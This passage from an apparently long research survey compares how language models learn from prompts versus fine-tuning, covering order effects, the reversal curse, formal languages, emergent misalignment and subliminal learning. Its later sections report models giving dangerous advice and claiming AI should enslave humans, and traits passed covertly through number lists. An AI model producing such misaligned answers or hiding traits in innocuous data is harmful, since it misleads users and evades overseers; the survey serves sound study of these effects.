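$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

do the same thing: each keeps one direction of its input and erases the perpendicular one. The direction is (1, 0) for the first matrix and (1, 1) for the second, which has no zeros. A pretrained model has no reason to store inputs and answers in separate coordinates, so it could carry out the hand-built algorithm with dense matrices.

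Shen and colleagues' better argument is that the projection matrix contains the step size divided by the number of examples, and that number changes from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. Softmax attention partly solves this problem by averaging instead of adding, but the proof for linear attention doesn't show how a model would adjust for the number of examples.

### The order of the demonstrations

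If two procedures are equivalent, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before each step, so their order doesn't change the result. Language models, however, often give different answers when the order of their demonstrations changes. Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can't be full-batch gradient descent, and this is hard to dispute.

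Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues trained on one example at a time, and the result of such training does depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a linear model's two weights start at zero and it is trained with a step size of 0.5. Example A has the input (1, 0) and the answer 1, and example B has the input (1, 1) and the answer 0. After one pass, the prediction for the input (1, 0) is 0.25 if A comes first and 0.5 if B comes first. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports theoretical work that supports the reply. The constructions in that work perform gradient descent on one example after another when each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

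Shen and colleagues tested stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step after each example or small batch, and Adam. They gave LLaMa-7B eight news articles with their categories, in ten different orders, and measured how much the probability of each possible next token varied. The probabilities varied much more in the prompted model than in any of the fine-tuned models. They found the same in Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

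However, they fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples and measured the variation every 20 passes. By the first measurement, most of the effect of order may have disappeared. In the example with A and B, the two predictions after 20 passes are 0.997 and 0.998, because training in either order approaches the same weights, which fit both examples. Shen and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity declined during training. The experiment therefore shows that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning run to convergence, but it doesn't test the single pass of Dai and colleagues.

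The kind of order effect is more informative than its size. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of numbers to sort into two classes. When the examples strictly alternated between class 1 and class 2, the model put every test pair into class 1, whatever its numbers, including pairs that the prompt had labeled as class 2. The prompt ended with a class 2 example, so class 1 was next in the pattern.

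Training on one example at a time would, if anything, favor the most recent label, which was class 2. It also treats each pair and its label as a separate example, so the sequence of labels isn't part of any input. With longer repeating patterns, such as 1-2-1-2-1-2-2-1, the effect was small or undetectable. Deutch and colleagues correctly reply that order dependence alone doesn't rule out gradient descent, but this particular dependence is hard to explain with gradient descent.

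### Different outputs and different activations

Shen and colleagues also compared a model's ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning, on four classification tasks. These lists overlapped much less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. The gap was similar when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, where an implicit model might be located.

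One problem with this comparison is that fine-tuning on eight examples worked poorly, with an accuracy of 42% on news and 49% on film reviews. With 512 examples it reached 69% and 75%, about what prompting achieved with far fewer. Most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates or amounts of training also had little overlap. Some of the difference between prompting and fine-tuning may therefore come from unstable training on a few examples.

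Newer models show a similar gap inside the network. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) tested whether a model fine-tuned on some demonstrations has the same activations as the original model with those demonstrations in its prompt. They trained Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with LoRA until the loss stopped improving. At the answer tokens, the two models' attention outputs were poorly aligned, especially in the middle layers, and more alike near the first and last layers. The comparison used the activations themselves rather than changes in them, and the two models share most of their weights, so the method should, if anything, overstate the similarity.

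Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the prompted activations. They first recorded the attention outputs of the model with demonstrations, then adjusted its weights so that it produced similar outputs without them. In some runs they followed this with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, averaged over five sets of four examples:

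| Examples | Test questions | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Activation matching | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Film reviews | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| Film reviews | Financial news | 41.9% | 68.4% | 71.3% | 82.4% |
| Financial news | Financial news | 63.6% | 67.4% | 63.1% | 78.7% |
| Financial news | Film reviews | 70.1% | 59.4% | 69.8% | 71.4% |
| School math | School math | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

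Fine-tuning transferred better than the prompt from film reviews to financial news, and worse in the opposite direction. Accuracy often varied by more than ten points between sets of examples, but these results show no sign that the two methods generalize equally.

In the table, activation matching came close to the prompt's accuracy when the test questions were of the same kind as the examples. On two other tasks it fell well short even with questions of the same kind, scoring 47.8% against the prompt's 60.4% on algebra and 6.9% against 37.5% on science questions that needed a written answer. It could also differ from the prompt on a new kind of question. When the examples were film reviews and the test used financial news, it scored 71.3% and the prompt scored 41.9%. So weights that match a prompt on one kind of question don't necessarily match it on another, and token-patches have the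 same problem. In another test, the examples were science questions with four choices and the new questions had eight. The accuracy of both the prompted model and the matched model fell as the number of examples grew.

Ordinary fine-tuning apparently didn't reach the weights that activation matching found. Mishra and colleagues measured how much the LoRA changes from different methods overlapped in direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no overlap with activation matching, while matching followed by fine-tuning had an overlap of about 0.39 with matching alone. They infer that fine-tuning on answers can't in practice reach the same weights. The overlaps don't justify that conclusion, because two random rank-eight changes in a space this large would also hardly overlap, and the model with an overlap of 0.39 started from the matched weights. The differences in accuracy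 between the methods are better evidence.

*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) aims to make gradient descent on a model act more like learning from a prompt. This would be unnecessary if the strong correspondence were true.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

The main advantage of the experiment by Confavreux and colleagues is that it compares in-context learning and fine-tuning at equal accuracy, which avoids the problem of strength. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line through the grid of possible pairs separated the two classes. The labels were the nonsense words "Baz" and "Rud", so the model could not infer the rule from their meanings. The researchers put up to 200 examples of each class into the prompt, or fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the same examples. They then tested both methods on all 10,000 pairs.

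In Llama3-8B, prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speeds, but generalized differently. With few examples, the prompted model tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with an example, which produced stripes along the rows and columns of the grid. Its boundaries also tended to fall near the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. When the true boundary was at 30 degrees, the model's boundary was too steep, and at 60 degrees it was too shallow. Fine-tuning also worked better for some angles than others, but its bias toward the diagonal was weaker.

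In the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, activations collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, while the prompted model kept more of the differences between inputs. The prompted model's activations for pairs that had appeared in the prompt also resembled one another, even when their labels differed. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast. LoRA reduced the collapse, but the result was still closer to full fine-tuning than to prompting. These are correlations, and Confavreux and colleagues did not test whether the collapse causes the difference in generalization.

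They think inference that uses expectations from pretraining fits their results better than literal gradient descent does. The preference for the diagonal is a good example of such an expectation, since text often compares numbers. But a learner that takes gradient steps on a small internal model could have the same preference if pretraining had given it features for comparing numbers. The experiment rules out the claim that prompting generalizes the way fine-tuning does, but it doesn't rule out every kind of gradient descent inside the forward pass.

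### Weaker versions that survive

These tests rule out the strong correspondence as a general claim about pretrained models, because the same examples can produce different outputs, activations and errors depending on whether they are in the prompt or in the training data. The tests do not refute the existence proofs or rule out the possibility that pretrained models optimize a small internal model, with its own kernel, when they process demonstrations. Deutch and colleagues note that their layer-by-layer variant resembles kernel methods of this sort.

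Kaneko and Baldwin found a looser similarity between in-context learning and training. They put several of a model's own outputs into its prompt, each with a score, and separately trained the model on the same outputs and scores by reinforcement learning. The two methods shifted the output probabilities in similar directions.

The most favorable recent evidence for the gradient descent account comes from Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They mainly studied AI systems that edit another model's weights, but they also compared ordinary fine-tuning with prompting. They taught Qwen2.5-0.5B six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, with 16 examples per task. The fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of test items. After the last layer,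 the average activation changes from fine-tuning and prompting had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.82, far above those Deutch and colleagues found.

Much of this agreement follows from the models' accuracy. The prompted model was right 89% of the time and the fine-tuned models about 87%. If their errors were unrelated, the prompted model and a fine-tuned model would both be right on about 77% of items. The high cosines are for the end of the network, where any two models about to give the same answer should be alike. The average cosine over the layers that training had changed was 0.41 for full fine-tuning and 0.54 for a rank-one change. Skianis and Likas also averaged the changes over all the test items before comparing them, so differences between items canceled out.

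The agreement was much weaker when the wording of the question format changed slightly, for instance from "Input" and "Output" to "Source" and "Target". The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell to between 17% and 30%, while prompting reached 80%. The comparison favors prompting, because the 16 examples in the prompt also used the new format.

Nor does a similar direction of change imply equal breadth. Suppose that careless financial answers in a prompt raise the score for carelessness by 1 on financial questions and by 0.4 on medical ones, while fine-tuning raises the same scores by 1 and 0.9. The cosine between the two sets of changes is

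$$\frac{1\times1+0.4\times0.9}{\sqrt{1^2+0.4^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+0.9^2}}\approx0.94.$$

By this measure the two methods are almost the same, yet breadth is 0.4 for the prompt and 0.9 for fine-tuning.

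## Facts and rules learned in the prompt and by training

A model that learns that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time* has enough information to say who directed it. Unlike the careless financial answers, this fact determines the answer to the new question, so researchers can mark it right or wrong. Models fine-tuned on such facts often answer the reversed question incorrectly. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences of the form "A is B" and then asked who B is. The models assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random name. The researchers note, however, that models can deduce the reverse when the sentence is in the prompt.

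### The same facts by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, systematically compared learning from the prompt with learning by fine-tuning. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the set into its prompt, then checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. Without fine-tuning or the facts in its prompt, the model performed near chance, so it had not learned the facts in pretraining.

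One test used celebrities that Berglund and colleagues invented. The 3,600 training examples always put the name before the description for some celebrities but used both orders for others, which showed that the order can vary. The model read a description of someone from the first group and had to choose among four names. With the facts in the prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, below the 25% that guessing would give, because it always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training.

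So the model's output tendencies explain part of the failure. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) reduced these tendencies by also training the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce names at random from the whole list. The fine-tuned model still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question.

Prompting's lead over training was smaller in other tests than in the celebrity test. In one, Lampinen and colleagues wrote 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Nonsense words may hurt performance when the prompt is long, since the prompted model also did much worse on the celebrity test when the celebrities had nonsense names.

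In simple deductions, the model had to conclude, for example, that all troff are yomp after learning that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. Fine-tuning beat chance, but prompting did much better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuned model can get some of these deductions right by association, because sentences linking X to Y and Y to Z make a sentence linking X to Z more likely. With "some" in place of "all", the same association can give a wrong answer.

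Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap in another family of models. They wrote 75 invented news items with 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and one question is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights answered the questions well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

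### Where prompting had little or no advantage

Fine-tuned models do better on reversals when the facts support one another. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and described the hierarchy in 2,200 short articles. The model fine-tuned on these articles did better than chance on reversals, though prompting did better still. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

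Prompting was hardly better than fine-tuning on categories for which the articles gave only the parent category and the model had to infer everything else. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on deductions with prompting than with fine-tuning. The two smallest models that Park and colleagues tried also struggled with news given in the prompt. The advantage of prompting therefore depends on how well a model can use a long prompt. Even for the larger Gemini model, Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the articles in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference.

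They also ran a preliminary test on an invented procedure that changes formulas, turning $b^x$ into $x^b$ and "sin" into "meep". Prompting was generally better with few examples but gained little from more, whereas fine-tuning kept improving. Performance on new combinations of the rules was about the same as on familiar ones. For this procedure, the two methods therefore differed in how well they learned the rules, but hardly at all in how well they generalized them to new combinations.

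### Why training can miss the reverse

Gradient descent on a small linear model shows how a learner can acquire a fact in only one direction. Let a name be the vector $(1,0)$ and the matching description $(0,1)$. Train the model to predict the description from the name, starting with all weights at zero. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1, one step gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

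This matrix turns the name into the description, but it turns the description into $(0,0)$, which favors no name. The reverse fact would need a nonzero number in the top right corner, and training to predict descriptions from names never changes that number. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) similarly proves, under simplifying assumptions, that training only on forward facts leaves the block of weights needed for the reverse at zero, so the right name scores no higher than the others.

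Implicit gradient descent on the same pairs would have the same gap. The attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues would store the names as keys and the descriptions as values, so a description used as a query would match no key. But a prompted model almost perfectly answers questions that give the description and ask for the name, because attention in a full transformer can match a question to either part of a sentence and retrieve the other part. The gradient descent account could explain this if the implicit model learned both directions at once, but that model would be minimizing a different loss from the one in fine-tuning, and equally broad generalization requires the same loss.

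### Training on the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues closed much of the gap by adding text generated by a language model to the training data. They had the model rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole training set in a prompt and asked what followed from each document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity reversals, and in many cases did better on the hierarchy.

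The additions only spelled out what the original facts implied. The gain shows that a model can store the reversed facts in its weights and recall them without seeing them in the prompt, which suggests that the training signal is the main limit. The model had already drawn the inferences in the prompt before training on them, so the gain does not show that fine-tuning taught it to draw inferences. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this by teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash a second set of facts without added inferences. On that set, a model that had trained on inferences about the first set did no better than one with ordinary fine-tuning.

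Changing what the model has to predict can have a large effect even when the facts stay the same. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on some facts in both directions and on others only forward, then tested the second group in reverse. Models trained with ordinary next-word prediction scored close to zero. They then tried two methods that sometimes hide the name and make the model supply it. In one, a model that reads in both directions fills in blanks. In the other, a left-to-right model reads the sentence with a blank and then writes it out in full.

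| Facts | Filling in blanks | Blanked sentence, then full sentence | Either method, name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative because those models could still learn from blanks elsewhere in the sentence, yet they failed completely when they never had to predict the name from the rest of the fact.

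Even the successful models seemed to store a fact and its reverse as two separate memories. The activations for the two were far apart. In the left-to-right model, a simple linear classifier given the change in activations from one fact to another could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or unrelated to it. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a nonlinear link could still exist, but this evidence suggests that training on the reverse adds a second memory to the weights without linking it to the first.

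The training signal also depends on what comes earlier in the same text. For the usual loss, the gradient for the right token's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The size of the gradient is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1, but only 0.01 if an earlier sentence has raised $p$ to 0.99. Park and colleagues saw this effect when they fine-tuned models on questions and answers that the models had written about the news. The fine-tuning worked well, and in mathematics and coding the larger models came close to what they achieved by prompting. But when each training text began with the news item itself, the models learned almost nothing, because they could already answer from the context and there was little error left to train on.

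### Bringing stored facts back into the context

If a model has the facts in its weights and only fails to draw the inference, recalling the facts before it answers should help. Chaudhry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall them in written reasoning. It then did about as well on deductions as a model with all the facts in its prompt, and the ability carried over to the second set of facts.

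Reversals remained hard. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model recalled many celebrities, including an architect and a hoverboard racer, and checked each one's description against the question. This method needs only the forward facts, but it fails if the model never recalls the right name or gets a description wrong. It performed better than plain fine-tuning but well below prompting.

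Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, instead used a retrieval system that always finds the relevant training document and puts it back into the context. This improved performance on many of the questions that models failed when relying on their weights alone.

### Learning the rules of an artificial language

Comparisons of rule learning have often treated prompting and fine-tuning unequally. Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, used problems with a hidden shortcut, such as a long sum in which one part is always multiplied by zero. Prompting with up to 32 examples usually beat fine-tuning on 1,600, though several models did better at arithmetic after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models were trained on each example only once. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, object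 that this is too little training. In their experiments, the median best number of passes through the training examples was 7.5 for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models.

Ghosh and colleagues used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. In one of them, a certain symbol always becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", another becomes "6 5" or "6 4 5", and higher-level rules combine such pieces into long strings. Researchers can generate unlimited new strings, and a program can check whether any string is grammatical. Pretraining doesn't teach any model the rules in advance, and the task needs no instructions that models might interpret differently. Researchers can also change one rule at a time to create languages that differ more and more from the original.

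Raw probabilities are hard to compare between prompting and fine-tuning, because the prompted model reads a different input and the fine-tuned model has different weights. Ghosh and colleagues therefore checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with one wrong token. A score of 0.5 means the model can't distinguish the two kinds of string, and 1 means it always can. They tested 18 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion weights, using up to 1,024 example strings, and chose the best number of training passes or prompt repetitions for each.

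On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models. All of them scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Performance also dropped more with prompting than with fine-tuning when the language used tokens that are rare in pretraining.

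On languages with changed rules, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original. In Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, prompting had also come close to fine-tuning on the original language, so in these models the two methods generalized about equally broadly. This is fairly good evidence that they can generalize alike on some tasks, but it may not extend to ordinary text. On a standard dataset of inferences between English sentences, fine-tuning did better outside the training distribution as well, although Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models had already seen the data.

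Two methods can also get similar scores while learning in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues compared how difficult the same test strings were for each method. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the two methods have similar inductive biases (preferences among the rules that fit the examples) when they have partly learned the language, and that these biases diverge as they learn it better. Some of the fall could also occur because all grammatical strings are about equally easy for a model that has learned the language well, in which case the correlation would mostly reflect noise.

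### Drawing a consequence and spreading a manner

Neither prompting nor fine-tuning generalizes more broadly overall. Models usually infer more of a fact's consequences when it is in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it. With an artificial language, models learn better from fine-tuning but generalize about equally far with either method. Researchers often report that traits generalize more broadly from training than from prompting, as with emergent misalignment.

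These findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of generalization. One is drawing conclusions that follow from the evidence, such as by reversing a fact or combining two facts. Generalizing more broadly in this way makes a model more accurate. The other is extending a manner of answering to cases that the evidence leaves open, as when a model that learns to give careless advice about money also gives careless advice about diving. Broader generalization of this kind may be unwanted.

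According to *Latent learning*, training tends to carry a task over to new inputs but often fails to prepare a model for a different task that uses the same information. This helps explain why training could be weak at reversing facts and strong at applying rules. Naming a celebrity from a description is a different task from describing a celebrity by name, while advising a diver is the same task as advising a saver, with a new question.

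The celebrity experiment of Lampinen and colleagues shows both effects. The fine-tuned model couldn't identify the person who fit a description, yet its habit of giving certain names carried over to questions where those names were wrong. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to recommend a volatile stock for emergency savings might be unable to say which question that advice had answered, and still tell a beginner to go scuba diving without training.

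## Traits taught by demonstrations and by training

Researchers first found emergent misalignment by fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to eight such questions about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

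*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4o showed no emergent misalignment when prompted with up to 256 insecure-code examples. Prompting and training used the same model and kind of data, so this seems to be evidence against equal generalization, but training used over twenty times as many examples. The null result also bears on how broadly the behavior generalizes only if the prompted model had begun to write insecure code about as often as the trained one.

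Training spreads the behavior unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested the models on 822 prompts from real conversations, chosen because a model could plausibly give a harmful answer. Before training, they measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training data. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the untrained models, the correlation was −0.07.

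When a prompt called for an evil persona instead, distance made no difference. So an instruction and training can both make a model broadly harmful while affecting different questions. This isn't quite a test of demonstrations, though, because an instruction can name a trait outright, so there is no taught domain for a question to be close to.

Misalignment also depends on the form of the data. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that made the same mistakes, and rewrote insecure code as advice to programmers. Models trained on advice became misaligned more often than models trained on code with the same content, with an average difference of 52.5%. The first test of prompting used insecure code, so it may have been less likely to produce misalignment.

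### Emergent misalignment from a prompt

Afonin and colleagues did find the effect in prompts when the examples gave advice. They put 16 questions with bad answers into the prompt, all from medicine, finance or extreme sports, and then asked an unrelated question. They tested 11 models from four families on 48 open-ended questions. GPT-4o scored each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 50.

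For nine of the models, they repeated the test with false but mostly harmless answers in the prompt, such as the claim that knowing a person's true name lets you curse them. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

| Model | 16 examples of harmful advice | 16 false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
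| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

The other two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, gave misaligned answers about 10% and 12% of the time after examples of harmful advice. Without any examples, the only such answer from any model was an unfriendly but legal one about keeping a neighbor off a lawn.

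The highest rate, 24%, is for false answers, but those covered many subjects, so the 21% for harmful advice is better evidence of spread from a single domain. Afonin and colleagues left out questions in the same domain as the examples, such as questions about scuba diving after bad sports advice. But they kept answers that brought that domain back in, which the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues excludes. For example, one model given examples of risky financial advice proposed merging all human minds into one network and called this a high-risk, high-reward investment.

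In both models tested, misalignment became more common as the number of false answers in the prompt rose from 2 to 32. Gemini 3 Pro showed some with just two. Insecure code again produced no misalignment in any of four models, even with 64 examples. Afonin and colleagues suspect the cause is a mismatch between the code in the examples and the ordinary prose in the questions. In one case, Qwen3 Max responded to a request for help with a hangover by writing a web server.

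Mixing truthful answers into the examples quickly weakened the effect. In Gemini 3 Pro, the rate fell from 24.2% to 7.9% when a quarter of the examples were truthful, and to 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original rate, when half were. If the model is inferring what the writer is like, we would expect some drop, since a writer who often tells the truth is probably not careless about everything.

### Following the pattern or staying safe

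A short instruction could also nearly remove the effect or make it much stronger. When Afonin and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to put safety first, its misalignment rate after false answers fell from 24% to 1%, and when they told it to put the context first, the rate rose to 41%. They explain the misalignment as a conflict between giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the context, both of which models learn in training. The results for Grok 4 fit this explanation less well. The safety instruction lowered its rate from 7.7% to 4.1%, but the context instruction barely changed it, to 7.3%.

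The models' written reasoning also supports this explanation. Of 264 pieces of reasoning that led to misaligned answers, 67% mentioned harm, danger or recklessness. In one, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that safety warnings would break the pattern, and then told a beginner that nothing bad would happen on a solo dive. The examples apparently hadn't made the model think that diving alone was safe.

Instructions can suppress trained behavior, as the refusal prompt of Zhao and colleagues largely did, and not only behavior taught by demonstrations. The difference in how well instructions work on the two may be one of degree, so it does not establish that prompting only changes which aim the model follows while training changes its values.

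Whether a model treats text as demonstrations or as documents matters as much as what the text contains. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a Gemini model the same eight harmful answers either as demonstrations or as excerpts from documents. The documents produced less than 1% broad misalignment, and the demonstrations raised it by 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sports advice. The gap was about as large on questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or law. An instruction to continue in the same style made the harmful documents cause misalignment too, but it had no effect when the documents contained safe advice of the same length. So misalignment required both harmful text and a reason for the model to continue it. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no gap.

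### Traits in meaningless data

In emergent misalignment, the examples show the trait in one domain, but *subliminal learning* passes on a trait through data that doesn't show it at all. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it chose owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

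In a typical version, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the student trains on 10,000 lists filtered to contain only numbers and separators. Data other than random numbers can also transmit a preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new kinds of training task, and an animal preference spread to the student in all of them.

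Cloud and colleagues also put the teacher's number data into a model's prompt as examples, but the model didn't acquire the preference. The strong correspondence predicts that it would have, because training on such data transmits the preference.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, this kind of training can't move the student away from the teacher's trait. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step toward the trait, which changes its weights by $\epsilon d$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for some unrelated inputs such as lists of numbers. The teacher's outputs on those inputs change by about $\epsilon Jd$.

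The student now takes one gradient step to match the teacher's outputs. With half the squared error as the loss, its weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,J^{T}(\epsilon Jd).$$

The match between this change and the teacher's direction is

$$d\cdot\Delta\theta=\eta\,\epsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves toward the trait or, if $Jd$ is zero, not at all.

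For example, suppose a model has two weights. Raising either weight by 1 raises its score for liking owls by 1, but only the first weight affects its score for the next number. The teacher takes a step of (0.1, 0.1), which raises its owl score by 0.2 and its number score by 0.1. The student then trains to match the teacher's new number score, and one step with a step size of 1 changes its weights by (0.1, 0). This raises the student's owl score by 0.1, half the teacher's increase, although the student never trained on a question about owls.

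If raising the first weight lowered the number score instead, the teacher's number score would fall, and the student would still have to raise the first weight to match it. Its owl score would therefore rise as before. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole effect as a chain of two kernels, the first from owls to numbers in the teacher and the second from numbers to owls in the student. With shared starting weights, the second kernel is the transpose of the first, so their product acts like a square and the sign doesn't matter.

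With different starting weights, the two kernels needn't match. Suppose raising the first weight in another student raises the number score but lowers the owl score. Learning to copy the teacher's numbers would then lower this student's owl score. The student's and teacher's number scores would also differ from the start, for reasons unrelated to owls, and training would correct those differences too.

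In practice, the effect is most reliable when both models come from the same original model. The guarantee depends on shared starting weights, but a trait can sometimes spread without them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites transfer between different models when the teacher's data cover a broad range of topics.

The theorem also covers only one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that doesn't guarantee later steps stay aligned with the trait. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher on digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's extra outputs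 on images of random noise.

The student learned to recognize 55% of digits, compared with 10% by guessing. Its gradient pointed slightly toward better digit recognition on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can thus transmit a lot if it persists across steps, at least in a small network.

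### No such guarantee for an implicit model

Implicit gradient descent doesn't come with this guarantee. When a prompted model reads the teacher's numbers, any gradient step it takes changes a small model inside its activations. The teacher's preference came from a change to its own weights or from a system prompt, so there is no reason to expect the small model to share the teacher's starting point or kernel. The link from owls to numbers then depends on the teacher, and the link from numbers back to owls depends on how strongly attention connects lists of numbers to a question about animals. That connection could be zero or even make the trait less likely to appear.

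The guarantee would hold if the teacher had also acquired its preference through a gradient step on the same small model and if the kernel were symmetric. The kernel is symmetric in the layer that von Oswald and colleagues built because the key and query matrices are equal. These matrices differ in a real transformer, so how strongly a question about owls attends to a number example doesn't determine how strongly a number question attends to an example about owls.

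The failure of the number data in a prompt is therefore consistent with implicit gradient descent on a small model, but it contradicts the claim that prompting has the same effect as fine-tuning the model itself.

Numbers in a prompt can still affect which animal a model prefers. In Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90%. But this prompt states a preference for one number, so the result doesn't show that a model can pick up a preference from lists of numbers.

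### Disputes over LoRA and optimizers

Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is in language models. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at a medium rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. After training at rank 32 under Qwen's usual system prompt, a model gave wolves as its answer 50% of the time under the same prompt, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt.

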